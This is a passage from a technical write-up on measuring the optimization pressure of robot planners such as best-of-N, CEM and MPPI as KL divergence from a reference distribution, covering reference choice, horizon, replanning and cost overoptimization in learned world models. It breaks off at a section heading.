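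Elite selection gives an intuition for $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Its KL divergence is $-\ln\rho$, so $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is $1/\rho$, the average number of draws needed to find one plan in the lowest-cost fraction $\rho$. That many draws is often not enough, because when $\rho$ is small, about 37% of batches of size $1/\rho$ contain no plan from that fraction.

The threshold is also imprecise at the KL values planners use. In the linear example, the log ratio has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. When the KL divergence is 8 nats, the standard deviation is 4 nats, so the uncertain range runs from about $e^4 = 55$ samples to $e^{12}$, roughly 163,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) resolves this uncertainty with an exact condition for problems that grow harder step by step. The density ratio at a typical draw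 from the target, divided by the number of samples, must shrink to zero. When the log ratio has no upper limit, as with Gaussians, the sample count must exceed $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ by a margin that outgrows the log ratio's fluctuations.

Sanz-Alonso's minimum sample sizes are easier to meet, because they only rule out batches that are certain to be too small. When the mean of a standard Gaussian shifts by 2, 3 and 3.5 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 2, 4.5 and 6.1 nats, and the minimum sample sizes are about 5, 50 and 217. A stricter bound, based on the chi-squared divergence that underlies the usual effective sample size, requires about 47 samples at a shift of 2 standard deviations.

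Williams and colleagues give the example of sampling 1,200 plans, each 2.5 seconds long, 40 times a second, which takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the car's dynamics every second. The natural logarithm of 1,200 is about 7.1, so if the temperature calls for a tilted distribution much more than 7 nats away, the batch cannot represent it. The KL computed from $\lambda$ then doesn't describe the planner that is actually running, so the KL of the weights is safer to log.

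### MPPI as gradient descent

Fazlyab and colleagues reach the MPPI update by a different route, which explains what happens when the planner repeats it. They treat $G(\mu) = -\lambda \ln Z(\mu)$ as an ordinary function of the sampling mean $\mu$, with $\Sigma$ fixed. It is a smoothed version of the cost, and its gradient is

$$\nabla G(\mu) = -\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[x] - \mu\right).$$

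Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. With the matrix $\Sigma/\lambda$ and a step size of 1, the new mean is exactly $\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[x]$. One MPPI update with unlimited samples is therefore one gradient step on the smoothed cost, and $\Sigma/\lambda$ sets its length. This helps explain the schedule in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025), which shrinks the temperature and the covariance by the same factor in each round. Doing so reduces the smoothing but keeps $\Sigma/\lambda$ constant.

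Their descent theorem again relates cost to KL through $\lambda$. Suppose that, for every mean, the variance of the tilted distribution is at most twice that of the sampling distribution in every direction. Then each update lowers the smoothed cost by at least $\lambda$ times the update's mean-shift KL. A run whose updates add up to 5 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$ therefore lowers the smoothed cost by at least 0.5. The 5 nats are a sum of KLs, each measured from the previous mean. The divergence from the original reference can grow much faster, as it did for CEM with a fixed width.

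Fazlyab and colleagues also prove that unit steps never raise the smoothed cost if the sampling variance is at least $D^2/12$ in every direction, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed plans. This condition is sufficient but very demanding. For 50 commands that each range from −1 to 1, $D^2$ is 200, so the standard deviation would have to be about 4. That is four times the standard deviation of LeWorldModel's reference distribution and well beyond the range of the commands.

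In a test on a simulated car steering through clutter, with 1,024 samples per update, going from one update to five lowered the average cost from 26.14 to 23.98 and doubled the runtime. Ten updates lowered it to 23.85 at nearly three times the original runtime. The simulated car's cost and dynamics were known exactly, so overoptimization could not occur, and the gains shrank only because the search had little left to improve.

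The theorem assumes exact averages, but weights from a finite batch give a biased estimate of the gradient. Fazlyab and colleagues leave a full analysis of that bias to future work. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) begins that analysis with error bounds for costs that satisfy certain regularity conditions. The bounds depend on the variance of the tilted distribution and on how concentrated the weights are.

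### KL as a control cost

In the derivation, KL is a price on using the controls. For two Gaussians with the same covariance and means $U$ and $\tilde U$,

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_t (u_t - \tilde u_t)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(u_t - \tilde u_t),$$

which is the quadratic penalty on large commands that control engineers have long used, here measured against the noise in the actuators. Wang, Williams and Theodorou obtain the same kind of penalty when the noise includes sudden jumps, such as gusts of wind, as long as the planner cannot change the rate or size of the jumps.

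This justifies KL only under the noise model. LeWorldModel uses its Gaussian to generate candidates, and the robot executes the commands it receives, so in that planner the KL term does not correspond to a physical cost. Williams and colleagues found the link between $\lambda$ and the control cost inconvenient, because lowering $\lambda$ sharpens the weights and also reduces the penalty on large commands. They separated the two effects by moving the reference distribution part of the way toward the current plan. The simplest form of MPPI moves it all the way, which removes the penalty. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each time step uses the previous plan as its mean and resets the covariance to its original value.

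Nor does the derivation say anything about errors in the cost. It has a single cost, $S$, and treats it as the truth. The tilted distribution gets the largest possible fall in predicted cost from each nat, and if the lowest predicted costs are mistakes, it is just as efficient at finding them. In the invented case with one flawed plan per thousand, drawing a single plan from the tilted distribution gives:

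| λ | KL (nats) | Chance of a flawed plan | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.1% | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 0.35 | 0.34 | 2.9% | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| 0.2 | 1.48 | 22% | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 6.58 | 97% | 0.23 | 2.94 |

With exponential weights, the true cost starts to rise at about a third of a nat, compared with 2.1 nats for best-of-N and 2.8 for elite selection on the same plans. Its minimum is also much higher, at 1.34 against 1.09 for best-of-N. The flawed plan's predicted cost is 0.8 below that of any ordinary plan. The size of that gap doesn't affect methods that select by rank, but exponential weights give the flawed plan at least $e^{0.8/\lambda}$ times the weight of any ordinary plan. The tilted distribution would not have this problem if the errors in the predicted cost were small compared with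 the spread of true costs.

A finite batch can hide the problem. With 100 draws at $\lambda = 0.1$, nine batches in ten contain no flawed plan, and the KL divergence of their weights from uniform is about 1.3 nats. In the tenth, a flawed plan takes nearly all the weight and the divergence rises to about 4.6 nats, the maximum for 100 draws. For a similar reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis doubt that a KL estimated from the samples can show whether there are enough samples. They suggest tracking the largest weight's average share of the total instead, but they also give a counterexample to this method, in which half of the target's probability is on one outcome that a small batch almost always misses.

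## KL divergence from a prior over plans

To measure a planner's KL divergence, an engineer has to choose a reference distribution, which distribution counts as the planner's output, and which of the two comes first in the formula. These choices are obvious for best-of-N but not for CEM and MPPI, where the same planner at the same moment can score a quarter of a nat, a hundred nats or infinity, depending on the choices.

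### Zero-mean noise or the previous plan

LeWorldModel's reference distribution is zero-mean Gaussian noise. MPPI usually uses a warm start instead, which means it samples around its previous plan. It drops the action the robot has just executed, shifts the rest forward one step, fills the gap at the end and adds noise.

Suppose a car's planner chooses steering and throttle for 25 steps, 50 numbers in all, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each. At every control step, the planner shifts the old plan forward, repeats the plan's final command to fill the gap at the end, and adds 0.1 to all 50 numbers.

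| Control step | KL from the shifted plan | Sum of those KLs so far | KL from zero-mean noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5 | 100 |

By step 20, the car is following a plan that random commands would almost never produce, even though each update looks tiny. If the planner leaves the plan unchanged at step 21, its KL divergence is zero from the shifted plan but still 100 nats from the noise. Measuring KL from the shifted plan would therefore hide any model error that the search exploits gradually, over many decisions.

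The adjustable reference that Williams and colleagues use lies between these two. Its mean is α times the current plan, where α is an adjustable parameter. With α = 0.9, the car's KL at step 20 is 2.1 nats, so choosing α to balance smooth driving against small commands also affects the measured KL.

A planner can keep its warm start and still have a fixed reference, because it can sample from one distribution and correct the weights toward another. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) writes out the correction for MPPI. When the planner samples $u + \epsilon$ around the old plan $u$, it adds

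$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_t u_t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(u_t + 2\epsilon_t)$$

to each candidate's cost. The weights then estimate the distribution tilted from zero-mean noise, even though no sample came from there.

### Learned policies as references

Some planners start from a network's prediction. *PRISM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict a Gaussian over action sequences from the encodings of the current image and the goal. It then multiplies this Gaussian by the planner's default one, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network predicts a command of 1 with standard deviation 0.5, the product has mean 0.8 and standard deviation of about 0.45.

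That product has a KL divergence of 0.72 nats from the default. Similar predictions in all 50 coordinates of a PushT plan would add up to 36 nats before the planner had scored any plans. If we measured from zero-mean noise, those 36 nats would count as optimization, even though they come from demonstrations rather than predicted cost. Optimization pressure should therefore be measured from the product.

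With 32 samples per round, PRISM beat the default planner with 128 samples on all four test tasks, by 8 to 35 percentage points. Much of the success still depended on search. When Wang and colleagues executed the network's guess directly, they succeeded in 28% of PushT episodes and 7% of Reacher episodes, compared with 81% and 60% when they started a search from it.

A learned sampler is unsuitable as a reference if it was trained to lower the planner's own cost. *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (Sacks and Boots, 2022) uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into commands and has a density that is easy to compute. The flow is trained to lower the planner's cost, so KL from it leaves out all the selection that happened during training.

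### Training data and model error

The best reference for tracking errors in the world model is the distribution of action sequences in its training data, given the current state, because the model has to extrapolate for other actions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) presents a planner that uses MPPI's exponential tilt with a fitted model of the recorded behaviour as the reference.

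Zero-mean noise is a poor substitute for such data. *Rethinking Actions* (Yang, Ai et al., 2026) measured how much consecutive commands differ in expert demonstrations, after scaling each coordinate to unit variance. On PushT the average difference was 0.35. Shuffling the commands within each episode raised it to 1.17, and independent Gaussian noise gives a similar figure. In the same paper, starting CEM from a learned continuation of the robot's recent commands gave an average success rate of 87% over five tasks, compared with 59% for LeWorldModel's usual planner.

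*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu et al., 2026) makes the clearest argument for using the training data as a reference. It adds a variational autoencoder to the world model. The encoder compresses four consecutive actions into a short code called a skill, and the decoder turns the skill back into actions. Both also take the current state as input, so the same skill can produce different movements in different states. A KL term in the training loss pulls the skills toward a standard Gaussian, and the planner starts its search from that same Gaussian.

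Let $e(s,l)$ be the model's prediction error when the agent uses skill $l$ in state $s$, let $\bar q_s$ be the distribution of skills seen in that state during training, and let $\pi_0$ be the planner's initial distribution. Their proposition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{l\sim\pi_0}[e(s,l)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{l\sim\bar q_s}[e(s,l)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q_s\,\|\,\pi_0)} .$$

The proof has two steps. If a quantity lies between 0 and $B$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence.

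The result holds when the error is bounded, and normalizing the model's encodings ensures this. It applies to one prediction step and the planner's first candidates, and it does not depend on the Gaussian. A corollary shows that the KL term in the training loss, averaged over states, is at least as large as the average mismatch, so lowering that term also limits the penalty.

To measure the mismatch, Couso Coddou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to all the skills in the training set. When they trained without the KL term, this Gaussian was 3.5 to 12.6 nats per skill from the planner's starting distribution, depending on the task; with the term, the distance was less than 0.001 nats. These figures pool all states, but the proposition concerns each state separately, and a pooled match does not guarantee a match within each one. Starting CEM from the fitted Gaussian removed the pooled mismatch,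 but success was no better than with raw actions. Raw actions, which they had standardized, also match the planner's mean and variance when pooled.

Prediction errors followed the same pattern. On recorded data, models were about equally accurate whether they used raw actions, skills trained without the KL term, or skills trained with it. On the planner's first candidates, models using raw actions or skills trained without the KL term had errors several times larger than on recorded data. Models using skills trained with the KL term had the lowest error on these candidates, except on PushT beyond 40 steps. For goals 80 steps away, planning over these skills raised the average success rate across three world models and four tasks from 42% to 62%.

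The proof does not require $\pi_0$ to be the distribution a planner starts from, so the planner's output $q$ can replace it. The inequality then bounds the model's error on the plans the planner selects, and Pinsker's inequality also allows the order $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\bar q_s)$. The bound is nearly useless as a calibrated scale, though, because the error can never exceed $B$ and the inequality therefore holds trivially from 2 nats upward. It also covers only the predictor, not errors in the latent distance, which can mislead the planner even in familiar states.

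Switching from one reference to another changes more than the zero of the axis:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{noise}}) + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{noise}}}{p_{\text{data}}}\right].$$

The last term depends on where the search ends up. If a planner starts with random jerky motions and finishes with a smooth push, its KL from the noise rises, while its KL from the demonstrations may fall. A planner that starts from noise also has a large KL from the data before it has selected anything. KL from the planner's own starting distribution, before the cost function is applied, is therefore the better measure of selection, and KL from the data is the better measure of exposure to model error.

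The two nearly coincide when the planner searches over Skill-JEPA's skills or over the noise that a learned policy turns into actions. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching over the noise, which makes the first round of search best-of-N over samples from the policy.

Even after such a start, later rounds of CEM can move far from the prior. By the best-of-N formula, random shooting with 9,000 evaluations stays within about 8.1 nats of it, and 30 rounds of CEM with the same number of evaluations can go much further. On Two-Rooms, with that budget and goals 80 steps away, random shooting over skills succeeded 94% of the time and CEM 69%. CEM's lower success rate looks like overoptimization, but CEM did better on PushT, where it succeeded 33% of the time and random shooting 22%.

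### Turning one plan into a distribution

CEM and MPPI each return a single list of numbers. A distribution with all its probability on one plan has infinite KL from any continuous reference, and this is as true of a randomly chosen plan as of an optimized one. To get a finite figure, an engineer can use one of these instead:

- **The distribution over seeds.** Run the planner many times from the same state with different random seeds, and treat the returned plans as draws. The best-of-N formula describes this distribution.
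- **The final Gaussian.** Use the proposal as it stands after the last update.
- **The mean shift.** Put the reference's own noise around the executed plan, which gives half the squared displacement.

A simple check is to apply them to planners that ignore the cost function. The table gives the expected KL, in nats, for a plan of 50 numbers and a standard Gaussian reference.

| Planner | Over seeds | Final Gaussian | Mean shift |
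|---|---|---|---|
| Executes one random plan | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| MPPI update with 300 equal weights | 118 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CEM refit to 30 random elites | 61 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Every entry should be zero, but KL computed from the distribution of plans over seeds counts consistency as selection. An average of 300 random plans comes out almost the same each time, so its KL is high even though nothing was selected. A planner with unlimited samples would return the same plan on every run, so its KL would be infinite at any temperature. Estimating a density in 50 dimensions from repeated runs is also infeasible without assuming its shape.

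The mean shift fails as a measure of optimization pressure for best-of-N because a single random draw in 50 dimensions already lies about seven standard deviations from the centre. It works better for planners that average their samples, but it does not detect selection that narrows the search without moving its centre.

The final Gaussian passes this check best. But over many rounds, most of its KL can come from the proposal narrowing, as in the earlier linear example, and the width has no direct effect on a robot that executes the mean. For CEM, it is therefore safer to log the KL contributions of the mean and width separately.

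### Which distribution comes first

The KL divergence on the axis takes the planner's output distribution as its first argument, as in Gao and colleagues' work on language models, so it averages over the plans the planner returns. The reverse order averages over the reference distribution, including plans that the planner almost never picks. For best-of-N, the reverse order gives $N - 1 - \ln N$, which is 293 nats at 300 draws instead of 4.71. For elite selection, the reverse order gives an infinite divergence because rejected plans have probability zero under the planner's output. The two orders do agree for Gaussians of equal width.

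MPPI's derivation uses the KL divergence in both orders. The objective uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the planner's output distribution first, and the projection step uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q_U)$, with the planner's Gaussian second. Kobayashi and Fukumoto (2022), in *Real-time Sampling-based Model Predictive Control based on Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, call the projection's order forward and show that CEM uses it as well. A forward projection favors covering every good region, so when there are safe routes on both sides of an obstacle, MPPI can steer between them and hit it. To avoid this, *Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2023) uses the reverse order to find a single good region.

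Kobayashi and Fukumoto built a planner on the KL divergence with its arguments in the reverse order, and it solved more tasks than the conventional method in their simulations. The planner's objective includes the KL divergence between the sampling distributions after and before an update. *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* (2022) interprets ordinary MPPI similarly, with a KL term that limits the size of each update.

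A variable named "KL" in planner code may therefore be the size of the last update or the remaining distance to the tilted target. Neither belongs on the optimization-pressure axis. The distance to the target is zero for a planner that matches the target perfectly, however extreme the target is.

### Estimates from planner logs

Kobayashi and Fukumoto give the formula for Gaussians with a separate width for each coordinate. With final means $\mu_k$ and widths $\sigma_k$, and reference values $\mu_{0,k}$ and $\sigma_{0,k}$,

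$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_{0,k}}{\sigma_k} + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\sigma_{0,k}^2} - \frac12 + \frac{(\mu_k-\mu_{0,k})^2}{2\sigma_{0,k}^2}\right].$$

The last term is the mean shift, and the others depend only on the widths.

| Planner | What to log | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ |
| CEM | Final means and widths | The Gaussian formula |
| MPPI, one update | Weights | $\ln N - H(w)$, measured from the current proposal |
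| MPPI, from a fixed reference | Final mean, noise covariance | The mean shift |
| CEM or MPPI over skills or policy noise | The same values in the searched coordinates | The same formula, as an upper limit on KL over actions |

The upper limit in the last row is exact when the map to actions is invertible, because KL does not change under invertible maps.

Clipping is not invertible, so it can reduce the KL. Suppose the robot limits a command to between −1 and 1, and the planner moves the mean of a standard Gaussian from 0 to 6. Before clipping, the KL is 18 nats. After clipping, nearly every command the robot executes is exactly 1, a value the clipped reference produces 16% of the time, so the KL between the executed commands is only 1.84 nats. Using the clipped mean in the Gaussian formula gives 0.5 nats, which is too low. Sacks and Boots avoid the problem by building the limits into their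 flow with an invertible function. *CLAW* (2026) has a related problem because it replaces each proposed latent action with its nearest neighbour in the training data, so the logged Gaussian no longer describes the actions the model evaluates.

iCEM, a version of CEM, draws noise that is correlated over time, so that motions are smoother. The coordinate-by-coordinate formula ignores the correlations. Take 25 steps of one command with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. Moving all 25 by one standard deviation in the same direction costs 12.5 nats by the formula, but the correct figure is 1.1, because correlated noise often drifts that way by itself. Moving them alternately up and down also costs 12.5 by the formula, and the correct figure is 228. The remedy is to use the noise's full covariance $C$ and compute $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}C^{-1}\Delta$ for a shift $\Delta$.

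Many planners set a floor on the proposal's width, which is 0.05 in PRISM. A CEM proposal that narrowed to that floor in all 50 coordinates would gain 125 nats of KL divergence from its width alone, and with a floor of 0.01 it would gain 205. Two searches that settle on the same plan could therefore differ by 80 nats just because their floors differ.

These problems get worse in high dimensions. Each refit adds sampling noise, and 30 elites also cannot determine a full covariance in 50 dimensions. The estimated distribution has zero variance in at least 21 directions, so its KL divergence from the prior is infinite.

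A small KL can also mislead. On PushT, Hegde and colleagues use a policy that turns ten noise values into five two-dimensional commands. Fewer than one standard Gaussian draw in 5,000 lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, so the policy has hardly ever started from there in training. Yet a search whose mean settles at the origin has a mean shift of zero. They rescale every candidate to the typical length of a random draw before decoding it. Only the direction then varies, so the reference has to be a uniform distribution over directions.

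### Planners that follow gradients

A gradient planner that starts from one fixed plan has no sampling distribution, so its KL divergence is undefined. Half the squared displacement is easy to compute, but it is a KL divergence only if we imagine adding the same Gaussian noise to the starting and final plans. The log should include at least the number of steps, the step size, and the predicted cost before and after optimization.

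Yudkowsky's measure is a better substitute. It is the negative log of the share of plans from a stated reference distribution that score at least as well as the planner's result, and an engineer can estimate it by scoring a large batch of those plans. It also works for CEM and MPPI. The batch size limits the largest value that can be estimated. If none of 10,000 reference plans does as well, the engineer can conclude only that the measure is above 8.1 nats, with 95% confidence. Scoring the batch takes more model evaluations than a full CEM run, so an engineer would do it offline for a few recorded states.

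Some gradient planners do start from a distribution. *LeWAM* (2026) samples a population of plans from a learned action distribution and refines them by gradient steps. If the whole refinement is a one-to-one map $T$ with Jacobian $J_T$, the output has a density, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ln p(x) - \ln p(T(x)) - \ln|\det J_T(x)|\big].$$

The determinant requires second derivatives of the predicted cost, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible for 50 numbers. The determinant also counts convergence as pressure. If each step brings every coordinate 10% closer to a single minimum, the determinant term adds 5.3 nats per step in 50 dimensions, and it keeps adding them after the plans have practically stopped moving.

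## Horizon, action dimension and replanning

The planning horizon $H$ is a poor measure of optimization pressure. A longer horizon means more actions per plan and more computation, but it also changes the problem the planner is solving.

### What changes with the horizon

Suppose a ball moves along a line, and each action shifts it by a standard normal random amount. The cost is the squared distance between the ball's position at the end of the plan and a goal 5 units from its start. Random plans of $H$ actions have an average cost of $25 + H$, which is 30 for five actions and 45 for twenty. The planner has selected nothing in either case, so the KL divergence is zero. The average costs differ only because the distance is measured after a different number of actions.

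Prediction errors also accumulate over a longer horizon. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) used a reproduction of LeWorldModel to predict the outcomes of recorded actions in the two-room navigation task (TwoRoom). After one planner action (five time steps), the model's error was 7% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. This rose to 9% after five actions and 19% after fifteen. A longer plan's predicted cost is therefore less reliable before any search begins.

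A longer horizon also enlarges the search space, since a plan of $H$ actions with $m$ numbers each has $Hm$ numbers in all. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) notes that CEM has more trouble finding effective action sequences as this dimension rises. A longer horizon can therefore weaken the search if the number of samples stays fixed.

KL can fall as the horizon grows. To bring the ball to the goal in equal steps, the planner must move the mean of each action by $5/H$, which gives a mean-shift KL of $H(5/H)^2/2 = 12.5/H$. This is 2.5 nats with five actions and 0.63 with twenty, because smaller actions are enough when the planner has more time.

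In published sweeps, lengthening the horizon has both lowered and raised performance. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of its CEM planner while keeping the world model's weights fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 actions on all four tasks. At 20 actions, the return on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% below its value at the usual horizon of 6. The paper attributes this drop to compounding prediction error, but sampling the larger space too sparsely could have the same effect. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) tried horizons of 3, 5, 10 and 15, with 30 CEM rounds throughout, and reports gains at 15 on TwoRoom and Reacher.

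### A plan's KL, action by action

Write a plan as $a_1, \dots, a_H$, and let $a_{<t}$ stand for the actions before step $t$. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each given the earlier ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence splits into one term per action:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(a_t \mid a_{<t})\,\big\|\,p(a_t \mid a_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

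By the chain rule, a plan's KL is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each step, so the opening part of a plan never has a larger KL than the whole plan.

Comparing each action separately, without conditioning on earlier actions, can miss part of the KL. Suppose a robot turns left or right twice, and the reference distribution decides each turn with a separate fair coin. If the planner picks the first turn at random and then always repeats it, each turn viewed alone still has a 50% chance of being left. The term for the first turn is zero, but the term for the second, conditioned on the first, is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. A CEM proposal with a separate width for each coordinate samples the coordinates independently, so if the reference does too, the KL is the sum of the KLs for the individual coordinates.

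If the planner shifts each of the $Hm$ numbers by $\delta$ reference standard deviations and leaves the widths alone, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{H\,m\,\delta^2}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, each number in a plan adds 0.125 nats. If each action has ten numbers, a five-action plan totals 6.25 nats and a fifteen-action plan totals 18.75 nats, even though the planner shifts every number by the same amount in both plans.

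The total KL also depends on how the engineer encodes an action. Singh's TwoRoom planner chooses a two-number command and holds it for five time steps, so a 25-step plan has 10 numbers. Choosing a new command at every step would take 50. If the planner shifts all commands by half a standard deviation, the average command at each time step is the same either way. But the KL is 1.25 nats when commands are held and 6.25 when they are chosen at every step, because noise drawn independently at each step rarely pushes in one direction for long.

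Dividing by $H$ removes this growth but makes best-of-N selection look weaker at longer horizons. The best of 300 plans is 4.71 nats from the reference at any horizon, which is 0.94 nats per action for five actions and 0.24 for twenty, even though the selection is equally strong.

Averaging KL over the actions also hides which of them the selection affects most. Suppose a planner pushes a frictionless ball with six successive forces, and the cost falls in proportion to the distance travelled. A unit of force in the first step moves the ball 5.5 units by the end of the plan, while a unit in the last step moves it only 0.5. MPPI's ideal target shifts each force in proportion to its effect, and KL grows with the square of the shift. The first force therefore accounts for 42% of the plan's KL, compared with 17% if all six had equal effects.

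### Plans, decisions and episodes

An agent that replans executes only the start of each plan. Suppose one such agent makes six-action plans at 6 nats each, with 1 nat on the first action, and replans after every action for 50 actions. Another makes a single 50-action plan at 12 nats and executes it open loop, meaning without using new observations.

| KL in nats | One open-loop plan | 50 replanned actions |
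|---|---|---|
| Per plan | 12 | 6 |
| Per executed action | 0.24 | 1 |
| Executed actions, whole episode | 12 | 50 |
| All plans added together | 12 | 300 |

The 50 nats are exactly the divergence between the agent and one that draws every action from the reference distribution in the same environment, measured over the whole sequence of observations and actions. The chain rule splits this divergence into observation terms and action terms. The observation terms are zero because the environment responds to a given history and action in the same way for both agents, so only the executed actions contribute. The reference has to stay fixed, since a sum measured from warm starts omits earlier movement. The 300 nats are not a divergence of this kind, because they include planned actions that the agent never executes.

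KL per plan is the better measure of whether a search is likely to reach a rare flaw in the predicted cost. If both planners used best-of-N, 12 nats would take about 442,000 draws and 6 nats about 1,100. If one plan in 100,000 is flawed, the large search would draw a flawed plan 99% of the time and each small search 1.1% of the time. Over 50 small searches, the chance of drawing at least one is 42%, and the agent would execute only one action of the flawed plan before replanning. The agent running the small searches is therefore less likely to be misled, even though its total KL over the episode is four times as large.

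The episode total is the right measure of how far behavior can depart from the reference. Making an event certain when its probability under the reference is one in a million takes at least $\ln 10^6 = 13.8$ nats, so a total of 12 nats rules that out but a total of 50 does not. KL per executed action indicates how extreme the individual commands are. If each action is a single number and only its mean changes, 0.24 nats is a shift of 0.69 standard deviations and 1 nat is a shift of 1.41.

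### More search or more feedback

Zhang and Li varied the search budget and how often the agent replanned. Their episodes lasted 30 time steps, and each plan covered six actions of five steps each. The small search (5 rounds of 64 plans) kept 8 elites per round, and the released search (30 rounds of 300 plans) kept 10. The agent either executed one plan to the end or replanned after every action. The table gives the percentage of 144 episodes that succeeded.

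| Task, model | Small, one plan | Small, replanned | Released, one plan | Released, replanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, JEPA-WM | 61.8 | 89.6 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 56.9 | 82.6 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 12.5 | 36.1 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 16.7 | 41.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 27.1 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 87.5 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 16.0 | 31.9 | 64.6 | 72.9 |

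Replanning helped in every row, but it also multiplied the amount of search by six. On PointMaze, the extra search can't fully explain the improvement, because replanning with the small search evaluated at most 1,920 plans per episode and still beat a single plan chosen from 9,000.

Zhang and Li ran another test on PushT to separate the effect of search from that of feedback. They had JEPA-WM plan once with 384 candidates per round, so that it scored 1,920 plans, as many as replanning did. The single plan succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52. In 27 episodes only the single plan succeeded, and in 9 only replanning did (p = 0.0039), so new observations brought no visible benefit on this task beyond that of the extra search.

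The two conditions scored equal numbers of plans but applied different amounts of selection. If the planner kept eight elites in both, $\ln(N/K)$ was 2.08 nats per round in each small search and 3.87 in the large one. Over five rounds, the totals are 10.4 nats for each small search, 62 for all six, and 19.4 for the large search. These sums are nominal, since refitting and sampling noise change the actual KL. The large search performed better, with more selection per search but less than a third as much per episode.

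Another of Zhang and Li's measurements suggests why the tasks differ. They ranked candidates by predicted cost and by real-outcome cost, and measured how far each ranking's top candidate fell short of the best one, on a scale where a random pick scores 1 and a perfect pick 0. For JEPA-WM's final candidates after a small search, switching from predicted to real-outcome cost cut the shortfall from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT. A new observation can correct a drifting prediction but not a latent distance that misranks real outcomes.

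Replanning may also have changed the objective. Success counted only at the last time step, so if every new plan still covered six actions, plans made late in the episode targeted a time step after it had ended.

### Predicted and received return at three horizons

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared predicted with received return at horizons of 10, 20 and 30. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones. The planners added the predicted rewards over $H$ actions to a learned estimate of the return after that. They included CEM, MPPI and two versions of a planner that improves a plan by solving a series of simpler approximate problems.

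For every planner, the predicted return was higher than the return the robot received. The excess was 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10, 2.20 to 2.44 at 20, and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. Compounding error or selection in a larger space could produce this rise. But the world models also differed between horizons. The figures at 10 pool six models over two tasks, while those at 20 and 30 each come from one model on a single task. Some overestimation was expected at every horizon because the training method deliberately fits the estimate of later return to the better outcomes in the data.

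Younger's data also show how return varies with the number of sequences per round when the horizon and model are fixed. At a horizon of 20, with 512 sequences per round, the average return was 2.07 for MPPI and 2.58 for CEM. With 95,040 sequences, chosen to match the running time of a slower planner, the returns were 1.69 and 1.41, calculated from the reported differences from that planner. At a horizon of 30, when the number of sequences increased from 512 to 120,000, MPPI's return fell from 1.59 to 1.13 and CEM's rose from 1.22 to 1.28.

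CEM's fall of 1.17 at a horizon of 20 looks like overoptimization, but it rests on 30 episodes, and Younger did not test the two budgets against each other. If the fall is real, the elite fraction doesn't explain it, since the planner kept the best eighth of the sequences (2.08 nats per round) at both budgets. A fallback rule may be involved. When the refitted mean broke the safety limit, the planner executed the best single sequence instead, and a larger batch makes that selection stronger.

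### A distant goal is not a long plan

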